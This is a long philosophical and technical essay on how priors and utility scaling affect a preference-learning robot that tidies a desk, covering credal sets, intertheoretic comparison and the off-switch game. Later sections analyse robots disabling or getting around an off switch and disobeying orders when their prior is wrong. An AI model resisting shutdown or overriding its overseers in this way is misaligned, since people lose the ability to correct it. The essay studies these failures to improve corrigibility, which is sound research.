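Adam Elga, a philosopher at Princeton, raised a different problem, which Chandler has also examined. Suppose someone offers the robot two bets in turn. One wins $15 if Alice doesn't want her desk tidied and loses $10 if she does, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a $5 gain. But if the robot's priors that Alice wants her desk tidied range from 0.3 to 0.7, the expected value of each bet could be as low as −$2.50, so a robot that guards against the worst case and considers the bets separately refuses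 both. A robot with any single prior would accept at least one.

Learning can also widen a credal set, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose the robot's probabilities that Alice wants her desk tidied range from 0 to 1. Her colleague, who knows what she wants, tosses a fair coin out of the robot's sight. The robot gives heads a probability of exactly 1/2, so it would accept a bet that wins 2 on heads and loses 1 on tails. Then the colleague truthfully says, "Either it's heads and she wants it tidied, or it's tails and she doesn't." Each prior now gives heads the same probability it gave to Alice wanting the desk tidied. The robot's range for heads becomes 0 to 1, so under the worst-case rule it refuses the bet. The same would have happened if the colleague had said the opposite. Before the colleague spoke, the robot would therefore have paid up to 0.5 to avoid hearing either remark, which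 is worrying in a machine meant to learn from people.

Bradley and other philosophers defend credal sets against this objection. One reply is that the range leaves out information. Each prior in the set connects the coin to Alice's wish in its own way, and the colleague has tied the coin to something the robot knows nothing about. The robot could avoid both difficulties in practice by planning ahead. Before the colleague speaks, a plan to accept the bet whatever he says is worth 0.5 under every prior. If the robot knows both of Elga's bets are coming, it can plan to take both. But to carry out the plan for the coin, it must accept a bet that its own rule would reject at that moment.

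### Choosing the set

Designers who adopt a set of priors still have to choose which ones to include. If they exclude values of w below 0.5 because they have never met anyone who cared so little about neatness, the probability of tidying that minimizes worst-case regret rises from 27% to 59%. Levi's rule allows the robot to tidy if the priors range from 0.3 to 0.7, but requires it to leave the desk alone if the upper end is 0.65. The designers used a set because they couldn't justify an exact probability, but now they need exact boundaries for the set. They could make the boundaries gradual by giving some priors more weight than others, but a robot that averages the priors using those weights is using a single prior again.

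Designers can use historical records to help set the boundaries of the set. They can also use disagreement within the team, since any prior that a careful colleague holds is a reasonable candidate. An exclusion is also easier to test than a precise probability. One customer who cares only about undisturbed papers is enough to show that designers were wrong to exclude w = 0, but no single customer can show that a probability of 0.3 should have been 0.35.

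## Whether strengths of preference can be compared across hypotheses

A prior over Alice's preferences, however well chosen, gives only the probability that she wants her desk tidied. To decide whether to tidy it, her robot must also compare how much tidying would benefit her if she wants it with how much it would harm her if she doesn't. The utility functions for the two hypotheses can't supply that comparison, because multiplying either one by a positive number doesn't change the preferences it represents.

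Suppose tidying is worth +1 under hypothesis A, which has probability 0.6, and −1 under hypothesis B, which has probability 0.4. Leaving the desk alone is worth 0 under both. The expected value of tidying is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = +0.2, so the robot tidies. Doubling every utility under B changes that expected value to 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the robot leaves the desk alone, although it has learned nothing about Alice and no probability has changed.

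### Probability times scale

Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, worked out what a designer is really choosing here. Write P(m) for the prior probability of hypothesis m, and uₘ(s) for the value of strategy s if m is true. (A strategy may include asking Alice questions and acting on her answers.) The robot looks for the strategy with the highest

Σ P(m) × uₘ(s).

Let bₘ be the lowest value that any outcome has under m, and kₘ the difference between the highest and the lowest. Then vₘ = (uₘ − bₘ) / kₘ represents the same preferences on a scale from 0 to 1. Substituting uₘ = kₘvₘ + bₘ turns the sum into

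Σ P(m) × kₘ × vₘ(s) + Σ P(m) × bₘ.

The second part is the same for every strategy, so it can't affect which one is best. Dividing the first part by a positive constant can't affect that either. The robot is therefore in effect maximizing

Σ L(m) × vₘ(s), with L(m) = P(m) × kₘ / Σ P(m′) × kₘ′.

Fallenstein and Stiennon call L(m) the loudness of hypothesis m. Only this product of probability and scale influences the robot's decisions.

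In the example, both scales start at 1, so B's loudness equals its probability, 0.4. Doubling B's scale raises its loudness to 0.8 / (0.6 + 0.8), or about 0.57. A robot that left both scales at 1 and gave B a probability of 0.57 would make the same decisions. Loudnesses add up to one, as probabilities do, but they don't measure how likely anything is, and they depend on how the designer standardized the utility functions.

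In an assistance game, this choice is implicit in the reward R. Scoring tidying as 3w − 2 assumes that Alice's weights on neatness and on undisturbed papers add up to 1 whatever w is. One could just as well assume that a unit of undisturbed papers matters equally under every hypothesis and divide the score by 1 − w, or assume this about neatness and divide by w.

| What is equal under both hypotheses | Value of tidying if w = 0.8 | Value of tidying if w = 0.4 | Probability of w = 0.8 above which the robot tidies |
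|---|---|---|---|
| The two weights added together | +0.4 | −0.8 | 67% |
| A unit of undisturbed papers | +2 | −1.33 | 40% |
| A unit of neatness | +0.5 | −2 | 80% |
| The gap between tidying and leaving | +1 | −1 | 50% |

All four rows describe the same two possible Alices. If each Alice has a probability of one half, the robot leaves the desk under the first and third rows, tidies it under the second, and is indifferent under the fourth.

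### Equal ranges and equal variances

Most proposals for choosing scales come from work on moral uncertainty, where the hypotheses are rival ethical theories. Ted Lockhart suggested in 2000 that each theory's best option should count as equally good, and each theory's worst option as equally bad.

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord show how giving theories equal ranges can go wrong. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion people living in agony. She gives 1% to a theory that sorts nearly all acts into permissible and absolutely wrong, with lying among the wrong ones. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. If the two theories have equal ranges, lying is as bad under the second as the ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so she should tell the truth, even if she gives the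 second theory only one chance in 100 million.

MacAskill and colleagues would equalize variances instead. The variance is the average squared distance of the outcomes' values from their mean, so it depends on all the outcomes, not just the two extremes. They want each theory's influence to reflect only its probability. A theory on which everything is equally good has no influence on a decision. If we plot each theory as a point whose coordinates are the values it gives the outcomes, its distance from the nearest such theory is proportional to the standard deviation of those values. Equal variances therefore put every theory equally far from having no influence. MacAskill and colleagues also report a second argument for the same rule, based on voting power.

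However, an average depends on what it is taken over. Suppose hypotheses A and B again have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and there are three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Value under A | Value under B |
|---|---|---|
| Desk left alone | 0 | 0 |
| Desk tidied | +1 | −1 |
| Papers shredded | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The standard deviations are 1.47 under A and 1.03 under B. Dividing by them makes tidying worth 0.6 / 1.47 − 0.4 / 1.03, or about +0.02, so the robot tidies. The robot could sort the papers by date or by subject, and Alice doesn't care which. If the designer lists these as two outcomes, the standard deviations become 1.43 and 0.89. Tidying is then worth about −0.03, so the robot leaves the desk alone.

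MacAskill and colleagues answer this problem by requiring a measure over the options, which assigns each a size. Dividing "tidied" into two then divides its size, so the variances stay the same. This removes the inconsistency, but the designer has to choose the measure. Maximum entropy also needed a reference measure, and nobody found a neutral one. If "tidied" has half of the total and the other two outcomes have a quarter each, the standard deviations are again 1.43 and 0.89, and the robot leaves the desk from the start.

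The designer must also decide whether to include every conceivable outcome or only those available in the present decision. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer the narrower set, largely because nobody could work out the variance over the wider one. The drawback is that when Alice's robot has only two options, equalizing either the ranges or the variances makes the gap between them the same size under every hypothesis, so the robot follows the more probable hypothesis. It would throw out some old letters if there were a 51% chance that Alice would slightly prefer them gone and a 49% chance that losing them would break her heart.

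MacAskill and colleagues offer equal variance only as a way to make decisions when theories can't be compared. They reject it as an account of how theories do compare, partly because it can't represent someone who comes to care less overall. Their example is Meursault, who reads nihilist literature and gradually stops valuing art, then other people, and finally his own happiness. If his variance has to stay constant, each loss makes his remaining values matter more, until he loses the last one and suddenly cares about nothing.

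### Looking for a shared unit

Another approach is to use something that matters equally under both hypotheses as the unit. Suppose two versions of utilitarianism disagree only about whether animals count. It seems natural to give a human life the same value under both. If a world with 100 humans is worth 100 under each, adding 800 animals that each count half as much as a human under the second theory raises the world's value to 500 under that theory and leaves it at 100 under the first. Giving the theories equal ranges would instead make the humans worth a fifth as much under the second theory as under the first, merely because animals also count. Christian Tarsney's *Rationality and Moral Risk* (2017) defends the general view that comparisons should depend on the content of the theories, including what justifies their values.

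Theories can agree on more than one thing, and each agreement may suggest a different unit for comparing them. MacAskill and colleagues compare a utilitarian, who adds up years of life, with a "prioritarian", who gives more weight to people who have had less by adding up the square roots of people's total years. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a drug would give each of them nine more years. Both theories imply that saving two women is twice as good as saving one, so one might use the value of saving one as the unit. That value is 25 − 16 = 9 for the utilitarian and 5 − 4 = 1 for the prioritarian. If the women are 64 instead, it is still 9 for the utilitarian but only about 0.54 for the prioritarian. One unit of prioritarian value therefore equals 9 units of utilitarian value in the first case and about 16.5 in the second.

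The second and third rows of the desk table have the same conflict. A unit of papers can matter equally under both hypotheses, or a unit of neatness can, but not both, because the hypotheses differ on how Alice trades papers for neatness.

A shared unit can also let one theory dominate. MacAskill and colleagues cite a calculation by the philosopher Brian Hedden that equates a unit of total wellbeing under total utilitarianism with a unit of average wellbeing under average utilitarianism. On that scale, someone who could raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion by halving average happiness should do it unless they are more than 99.9999999916% sure of average utilitarianism. MacAskill and colleagues don't think such results refute a comparison. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the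 enormous stakes were no reason to treat that outcome as less bad than it would be.

### What a Harsanyi-style theorem fixes

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a society should combine its members' preferences. Hänni and Popper (2023), in *Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty*, a draft paper, apply it to moral theories, and it carries over to hypotheses about Alice. Suppose that the preferences under each hypothesis obey von Neumann and Morgenstern's rules, and that the robot's own preferences do too. Suppose also that whenever one gamble is at least as good as another under every hypothesis, the robot considers it at least as good. Then the robot's utility function must have the form

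U = c₀ + Σ cₘ × uₘ,

where no cₘ is negative.

The weights have to stay the same from one decision to the next, which excludes some methods. Suppose A and B are equally likely. On Monday the robot chooses between an option worth 10 under A and one worth 1 under B, and on Tuesday between an option worth 1 under A and one worth 10 under B. Each option is worth nothing under the other hypothesis. If the robot equalizes the ranges separately each day, it faces a tie both times. Tossing a coin each day has an expected total of 5.5 under either hypothesis. Taking the larger gain each day gives 10 under either, so the robot should do that. This argument only compares Monday's gains with Tuesday's under the same hypothesis, so it doesn't require any comparison between A and B. Hänni and Popper use cases like this against Nash bargaining, which treats the theories as negotiators and also fails when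 applied to each decision separately.

The theorem doesn't fix the weights. Hänni and Popper note that any set of positive weights is compatible with any set of positive probabilities, since one can rescale each utility function by cₘ / P(m). They also adapt a later theorem to robots that learn. The weights then change by Bayes' rule as evidence comes in, but the later theorem doesn't fix the starting weights either. A robot uncertain between hypotheses A and B can therefore meet every condition of the theorem whether it tidies the desk or leaves it.

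### Dropping the theories

The philosopher Jennifer Carr proposed in 2020 that we can avoid comparing theories by not assigning probabilities to theories at all. We should instead assign them to statements about the true value of each option, whatever theory turns out to be correct. Carr's later paper, *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, gives the rule as

expected value of a = Σ λ × P(the true value of a is λ),

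where the sum runs over the possible values λ. All these values are on one scale, so the robot can average them.

But someone has to put the strengths of preference on a common scale. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, imagines a man who can't decide whether to eat fish because he is torn between the views of the philosophers W. D. Ross and Peter Singer. He finds a manuscript in which Ross recommends maximizing one function, and a blog in which Singer recommends another. He no longer needs to think about the theories behind the functions, but he has no reason to believe that the functions use the same unit.

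Aboodi thinks that Carr's method can work for someone who builds all the hypotheses personally. For example, Inti is deciding whether to order fish and is unsure whether animal suffering matters. If it doesn't, she rates eating the fish at +1 and avoiding it at −1. If it does, she still rates avoiding it at −1, for her own frustration, but rates eating it at −6. She considers the two possibilities equally likely, so the expected values are −2.5 for eating and −1 for avoiding, and she orders something else. The comparison is justified because she deliberately used the same unit under both hypotheses.

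Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, also takes the scale from one person's desires. On this view, someone who is uncertain between moral theories should ask how much they would want each option supposing that a given theory were true, rather than how much value the theory assigns to it.

Alice could use either method if she were unsure what she wanted. Her robot has a harder task because it has no desires with which to compare the possible Alices. A designer who expresses every hypothesis in the same unit is like Inti, but without access to Alice's feelings. If one system learns a reward function from Alice's words and another learns one from her actions, a robot that combines the two is like the man with the manuscript and the blog.

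### One person or rival theories

It isn't clear whether these comparisons are easier or harder when the hypotheses are about one person's preferences. Fallenstein and Stiennon think they are harder when a machine is learning somebody else's utility function, because the function is then only a way to describe choices, and nothing in the choices makes preferences under one hypothesis "twice as strong" as under another. MacAskill and colleagues point out that we ordinarily compare strengths of preference, both between people and within one person's life. Most people would understand the claim that Alice minds mess less than she did ten years ago.

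Makins distinguishes two difficulties in comparing value across moral theories. The theories may have different conceptions of what value is, leaving nothing common to measure. Even if they share a conception, the theories don't determine the relative size of their units. The first difficulty mostly disappears for Alice's desk, since both hypotheses concern what matters to the same woman. The second remains but is often manageable, because hypotheses about her desk usually agree about what matters in the rest of her life.

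Suppose, under A, Alice would pay up to $5 to have the desk tidied, and under B, up to $10 to have it left alone. Her income and the other things she could buy are the same either way, so it is reasonable to assume that a dollar matters equally to her under both hypotheses. Then B's scale should be twice A's, its loudness is 0.57, and the robot should leave the desk alone. The assumption would fail if B were the hypothesis that Alice is an ascetic who cares little for anything money can buy. Hypotheses that differ on nearly everything in her life are about as hard to compare as rival moral theories.

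Alice's mistakes might also provide a common unit for strength of preference. Under the usual noisy-rationality model with β = 1, she leaves the desk alone 73% of the time if tidying is worth −1, and 88% of the time if it is worth −2. A robot that assumes the same β under every hypothesis can therefore infer stronger preferences from more consistent choices. But her choices depend only on β multiplied by utility, so the 88% could equally come from a weaker preference and a higher β, which would mean she chooses more carefully.

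### Which answers it damages

This problem most damages the claim that information alone determines the right prior, because such a prior would still not determine what the robot does. Maximum entropy assigns probabilities to hypotheses but doesn't put their utilities on a common scale. Invariance under redescription doesn't do so either. Two designers may translate their probabilities perfectly between the weight w and the exchange rate r, but if one scores tidying as 3w − 2 and the other as r − 2, their robots can still act differently. Appealing to the symmetry of utility functions under rescaling only restates the problem.

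Simplicity priors are especially vulnerable if utilities have no upper limit. An instruction to multiply every utility by 10^100 might add only 20 bits to a program, which lowers the hypothesis's probability by a factor of about a million. Even so, the hypothesis's weight in the expected-utility calculation rises by a factor of about 10^94, so the robot would act on whichever hypothesis contained the largest utilities. Limiting every utility function to the range from 0 to 1 prevents this, but that is Lockhart's rule, which has the weakness shown by Sophie's case.

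Guarding against the worst case still requires comparing scales. With A and B on equal scales, the robot minimizes its worst-case regret by tidying with probability 1/2. If B's scale doubles, the probability falls to 1/3. A designer who uses a set of priors could also include a range of scales. But if the set allows every positive scale, the robot can rule out an option only when some alternative is at least as good under every hypothesis and better under at least one. When Alice may or may not want a desk tidied, the robot can't rule out either tidying it or leaving it alone.

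This problem is least serious for the subjective view, whose defenders already expect to rely on judgement. Fallenstein and Stiennon suggest choosing loudnesses directly. But a loudness is harder to check than a probability. A designer can check a 70% probability that a customer wants a tidy desk by counting the customers who do, but no such count can show that a loudness of 0.57 was right.

Priors based on facts about people allow these comparisons fairly well, provided that researchers collect the right facts. A survey that asks only whether people want their desks tidied gives probabilities but no scale for comparing strengths of preference. One that also asks how much they would pay, or how many minutes they would give up, measures those strengths in a unit that most hypotheses share. Where hypotheses also disagree about the value of money and time, comparing them would require a measure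 of how strongly people feel that doesn't depend on their choices. For rival moral theories, it is hard to see what that measure could be.

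## How much the prior decides what the machine does

Once designers have settled the probabilities and the scales, the prior may have a large effect on what the robot does or hardly any, depending on what the robot can find out before it acts, how reliable its informant is, and how much is lost by asking.

### A machine that cannot learn

A robot that has to act at once uses only the average of its prior. The same holds for long plans if the robot will get no further information about what Alice wants, because a plan's value is a sum of rewards, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues recall that such a robot behaves the same if its distribution over reward functions is replaced with the average reward function. For example, a robot that is certain tidying is worth 0.25 will tidy, and so will one that thinks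 tidying is equally likely to be worth +10.25 or −9.75.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) shows how such an average can control behavior. In its example, a machine faces two doors, one hiding gold (a reward of 10) and the other a tiger (a reward of −100). It can listen for the tiger first, which has a reward of −1. The machine must infer the rewards by watching an expert who already knows where the tiger is and walks straight to the gold. The expert never listens, so the demonstrations contain no information about the reward for listening. A machine that only imitated the expert would open a door at random, for an average reward of −45.

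The designers therefore have to supply a prior over the reward for listening. During the task the machine learns about the doors but never sees a reward, so only the average of this prior enters its calculations. When Vuorio and colleagues set the average close to the value of the gold, the machine listened for longer and found the gold more often than it did with lower averages. When they set it equal to the value of the gold, the machine never opened a door. They saw the same pattern in a larger maze, where a range of intermediate averages worked about as well as rewards written by hand.

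A prior can be badly wrong here and still do no harm. If listening always revealed the tiger, the machine would prefer listening once and opening the right door to guessing, as long as it believed the penalty for listening was less than 55, when the true penalty is 1. But the designers had to know in advance which actions were safe for exploring.

### The off-switch game

The average stops being enough once the robot can ask. Suppose it is considering tidying Alice's desk, and let U be the value of tidying to her. Alice knows U, while the robot has only a prior over it. In the off-switch game the robot moves first. It can tidy at once, it can announce its plan and wait for her to decide, or it can switch itself off. The payoffs, which both players share, are:

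| What the robot does | If Alice would switch it off | If Alice would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Tidies at once | U | U |
| Announces its plan and waits | 0 | U |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 |

Let π(U) be the probability that Alice lets the robot go ahead when tidying is worth U. The robot's incentive to defer is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

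If Alice is rational, she lets the robot go ahead exactly when U is positive. Waiting therefore helps a robot that would otherwise have tidied, because she stops it when tidying is bad, and also one that would otherwise have switched itself off, because she lets it tidy when tidying is good. This gives the main theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the prior gives some probability to tidying being good and some to its being bad, so even a robot that is 99.9% sure Alice wants a tidy desk still waits for her.

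If this theorem's assumptions held, the dispute over priors would hardly matter for deference, since any prior that leaves both possibilities open would be enough. The theorem assumes that Alice never makes mistakes, that asking her has no downside, and that her decision is the robot's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, consult them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the absence of other sources as a further condition for deference, on top of a calibrated prior and a sufficiently rational human. Another variant, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), drops the assumption that the players can observe everything.

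Alice's decision also has to depend on U. If she switched the robot off at random, waiting could never be better than both tidying and stopping.

### What asking is worth

For a normal prior (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the incentive has a simple form. A normal variable U and a smooth function f satisfy

E[U × f(U)] = μ × E[f(U)] + σ² × E[f′(U)].

Using Alice's policy π as f, and subtracting μ if it is positive, gives

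Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × P(correction).

In a correction, Alice overrules the robot's best guess by switching it off if μ is positive or letting it go ahead if μ is negative. E[π′(U)] is the average slope of her policy, or how sharply her willingness to let the robot tidy rises with the value of tidying. Asking is worth more when the prior is wide and Alice responds sharply to that value, and less when the robot already expects a large gain or loss.

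If Alice is rational, her policy jumps from 0 to 1 at U = 0, so the average slope is the height of the bell curve at zero. With μ = 0.25 and σ = 0.25, the height is 0.97 and the chance of a correction is 16%, so Δ = 0.0625 × 0.97 − 0.25 × 0.16, or about 0.02. With the same μ and σ = 1, the height is 0.39 and the chance of a correction is 40%, so Δ is about 0.29.

Now suppose that each question interrupts Alice, which is worth −0.1 to her. The table adds a prior that isn't normal, on which tidying has a 99% chance of being worth 0.35 and a 1% chance of being worth −9.7, perhaps because the pile contains a will that the robot might lose. If the robot would otherwise tidy, the value of asking a rational Alice is the average loss she would prevent, which here is 0.01 × 9.7 = 0.097.

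| Prior over the value of tidying | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that tidying is bad | Value of asking | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow bell curve | 0.25 | 0.25 | 16% | 0.02 | tidies without asking |
| Wide bell curve | 0.25 | 1 | 40% | 0.29 | asks |
| Small gain, rare disaster | 0.25 | 1 | 1% | 0.097 | tidies without asking |

All three robots expect the same gain from tidying. The wide bell curve and the rare-disaster prior also have the same standard deviation, yet only one of those two robots asks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that more uncertainty gives a robot a stronger incentive to keep its off switch. This is right for normal priors, but in general the effect depends on the kind of uncertainty.

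The robot that risks the disaster is reasoning sensibly, since asking would lose 0.1 each time and prevent an average loss of 0.097. But it would have asked if its designers had put the chance of disaster at 1.1% instead of 1%, or if they had doubled the scale of the disaster hypothesis. Nobody can estimate the probability of a rare disaster to within a tenth of a percentage point, so in a case like this, whether the robot consults Alice depends on the part of the prior that its designers know least about.

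### When Alice makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child an off switch. They prove that a robot with no uncertainty about U should wait for a person's decision only if that person is perfectly rational.

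Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption of a normal prior. In their analysis, the robot's choice depends on five quantities:

- p, the probability that tidying is good for Alice
- g, the average gain if it is good
- l, the average loss if it is bad
- c₁, the probability that she decides correctly if it is good
- c₂, the probability that she decides correctly if it is bad

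Tidying at once is worth p × g − (1 − p) × l. Waiting is worth

p × c₁ × g − (1 − p) × (1 − c₂) × l.

(The theorem as printed has c₂ in the last term, but the proof correctly uses the probability of a mistake.) The formula is exact if Alice's chance of a mistake depends only on whether tidying is good or bad, not on how good or bad it is. A noisily rational Alice makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so with a spread-out prior the five averages understate the value of asking her.

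The formula is exact for the robot that considers only w = 0.8 and w = 0.4, because there is only one possible gain (0.4) and one possible loss (0.8). The table shows what this robot does if asking is free and Alice is noisily rational with reliability β.

| Reliability, β | Leaves the desk without asking if P(w = 0.8) is below | Tidies without asking if P(w = 0.8) is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 77% |
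| 2 | 33% | 84% |
| 5 | 4% | 94% |

The robot asks Alice when its starting probability is between the two figures in a row. One designer might count Alice as a customer and start the robot at 70%, while another counts her as a lawyer and starts it at 30%. If Alice is fairly reliable (β = 5), both robots ask her. If she is less reliable (β = 2), only the robot that starts at 70% asks, and the other leaves the desk alone. The designers' disagreement about how to classify Alice therefore matters more when they trust her answers less.

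### When the prior is wrong

These results assume that the robot's prior and reward function are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when they aren't. (CIRL is the original name for assistance games.) In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error, which would make the robot calculate 2 + 52θ instead.

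The faulty robot takes the risky option whatever the person tells it, because the option appears to be worth more than 1 under either value of θ. θ is 1 in half of these cases, so the person has a 5% chance of losing 50, an average loss of 2.5. No outcome in the game is worth more than 2, so the person can expect to lose however they behave.

Letting the robot decide whether to obey a shutdown order doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from stopping. A switch that overrides the robot's calculations is better, because the person can then order the safe option and shut the robot down if it disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot will get around the switch if it can. Carey also considers compensating the robot for being switched off with as much reward as it would have expected from continuing. That works if avoiding the switch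 would reduce the robot's reward, but fails if the robot can gain even slightly by avoiding it, say by using the switch's parts for something else.

Carey says a wrong prior would cause the same problems "with trivial modification". Suppose the reward function is correct, but the prior probability of θ = 1 is one in a billion. The person orders the safe option, the robot ignores the order, and the person then orders a shutdown. If people rarely give mistaken orders (under 1% of the time in Carey's model), each order multiplies the odds on θ = 1 by a few hundred. After both orders, the robot's probability for θ = 1 is only around 0.02%, and stopping would look worthwhile only at about 4%.

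Any design can fail if somebody programs it wrongly, but some designs need fewer things to go right. Carey would like shutdown to depend on something like one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on an entire prior being free of errors.

### Obeying the first order

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) consider orders of every kind, not just shutdowns. At each step a person orders an action, and the robot decides whether to carry it out. They prove that if the robot's prior and its model of the person are correct, acting on the average of its posterior is at least as good as always obeying. It is better if the person makes mistakes, but the robot must sometimes disobey to do better.

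With a different prior, the robot may disobey from the start. The robot that began with a probability of 0.2 on w = 0.8 reached only 0.51 after watching Alice tidy, short of the 2/3 it needed to tidy. If it receives an order to tidy instead of watching her, and treats the order as equally strong evidence, it will refuse. Milli and colleagues show that a robot acting on its posterior average can't be guaranteed to follow even a reasonable first order, because some priors make it refuse.

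A robot can avoid such refusals by ignoring its prior and adopting whichever reward function makes the order most probable. Milli and colleagues prove that this robot follows any first order that would be best under some reward function. (They have to limit the size of the reward function, because after one order the likelihood keeps rising as preferences become more extreme.) The robot's behavior also doesn't depend on how reliable it assumes the person to be, whereas for a robot with a prior, that assumption determines how much evidence it takes to outweigh the prior.

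The robot without a prior was tested in simulations with ten actions and ten features of the world that a person might care about. As it learned, it earned more reward than a blindly obedient robot and obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best. When irrelevant features were added to its list, it obeyed more than it would have with the correct list, but still did better than the blindly obedient robot. With features missing, it obeyed less than it should have and sometimes did worse than the blindly obedient robot.

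Leaving out a feature has the same effect as giving a prior probability of zero to anyone caring about it. If Alice's robot has no feature for her mother's letters, it has to explain her order to leave that pile alone in some other way, perhaps as a mistake. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few. They also suggest that the robot obey the first ten orders and check, for each one, whether the ordered action is the best one under the reward function it would infer from that order alone. If many orders fail this check, the robot is probably missing a feature and should go on obeying. In the simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did little harm when they weren't.

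However, a robot that ignores the prior has no expectations about what people want, so it has no reason to doubt that it heard "burn the papers" correctly. It seems sensible to give the prior little weight when an order is easy to reverse and much more when it isn't, but the designers then have to decide which orders are easy to reverse.

### Six priors for one taxi

Few researchers have varied the prior while keeping everything else the same. More often, they choose one without comparing it to others. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), for instance, mentions uniform, Gaussian and Beta priors as possibilities but assumes a uniform one.

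Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, did make the comparison. They filmed the faces of 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 dollars for picking up a passenger and lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on the taxi's earnings. They trained a neural network to predict from the viewers' expressions which kind of event had just happened. Three kinds of event can be ranked from best to worst in six ways, and they could apply Bayes' rule to the network's predictions to infer which ranking the viewers had in mind.

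Cui and colleagues ran this inference from six priors, 100 times each, on recordings they had kept out of the training data. With enough reactions, it reached the correct ranking from four of the six. The hardest prior to recover from put 90% probability on a nearly correct ranking, which had passengers as best but swapped the roadblock and the parked car. They concluded that the inference is sensitive to the prior, and recommended a uniform prior unless another is justified.

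The nearly correct prior was harder to overcome than the priors that favored the reverse of the truth, probably because people's faces looked much the same after both kinds of collision. The prior left 2% for the correct ranking, making the odds 45 to 1 against it, and each reaction shifted those odds only slightly. Passengers were easier to tell from collisions, because people tended to nod at good events and frown at bad ones. The error is also less harmful than a complete reversal, since the taxi would still look for passengers, though it would hit a parked car to avoid a roadblock. The viewers watched a taxi with fixed behavior, and results might differ for one that changed its driving as it learned.

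In an extreme case, an observation can leave the robot's prior unchanged even if the person never makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that if an action is among the best for two different goals, seeing it can't make the robot certain of the true one. Suppose the robot assigns a 20% probability to Alice wanting a tidy desk and 80% to her wanting to work, and she fetches a folder from the shelf. If that is the only sensible way to start on either goal, the probabilities don't change. If there is one other equally good way to start work, the probability that she wants a tidy desk rises only to 33%.

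### Keeping options open

A robot that can't ask Alice anything today may still expect her to tell it something later. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) analyze an assistance game in which the person reveals the true reward function after a delay, and the robot can learn nothing about it until then. They prove that the value of the robot's behavior before the revelation has two parts, both averaged over the prior: the reward it collects in the meantime, and how well it will then be able to pursue the goal it turns out to have.

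The result is easiest to use if the person has a fixed chance q of revealing the reward function at each step. (If designers know only the average delay, this is also the assumption that maximizes entropy.) Until then, the robot should act as though the reward for being in state s were

(1 − q) × E[R(s)] + q × E[V(s)],

where E averages over the prior and V(s) is the most that the robot could achieve from s if it knew the reward function to be R. It should also discount the future more steeply, by (1 − q) × γ per step instead of γ. In the first term, averaging comes before any planning, just as it does for a machine that never learns. In the second, the robot imagines planning separately for each goal and then averages the results, so the spread of the prior matters as well as its mean.

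If the prior gives every state the same average reward, as the symmetric priors did for a tidy desk and a burning one, the robot acts only to keep its options open. The prior gives it no reason to avoid fire itself, but it avoids burning the desk because a burnt desk is useless for nearly every goal. Only the average reward matters if all states leave the robot equally able to pursue later goals, or in the limit as the revelation moves further into the future.

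The prior strongly affects how long the robot should keep an option open. Suppose throwing out Alice's old papers is worth +1 per day from then on if she wants them gone and −1 per day if she doesn't, and the robot values each day at 0.9 times the day before. Alice is away, but will say what she wants when she returns.

| Probability that she wants them gone | Value of throwing them out now | Value of waiting one day | Longest absence for which the robot waits |
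|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 4.5 | any length |
| 70% | 4 | 6.3 | 5 days |
| 90% | 8 | 8.1 | 1 day |
| 99% | 9.8 | 8.9 | doesn't wait |

A designer who raises the prior from 70% to 90% therefore cuts the robot's waiting time from five days to one. At 99%, the robot may get rid of Alice's papers while she is away for a single night.

Turner and colleagues admit that this prior is hard to specify in practice. They suggest that existing methods for avoiding side effects produce reasonable behavior under many priors. They tested one called attainable utility preservation, which penalizes a robot for changing how well it could pursue a set of randomly generated goals. In one small grid world, the robot could reach its target sooner by pushing a crate into a corner, where the crate would be stuck permanently. The researchers let each robot act for ten steps and then revealed a new goal. The robot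 with the penalty did better than one without it on 780 of 1,000 random goals. In another world, where the danger was bumping into a person, it did better on only 493, and they weren't sure why.

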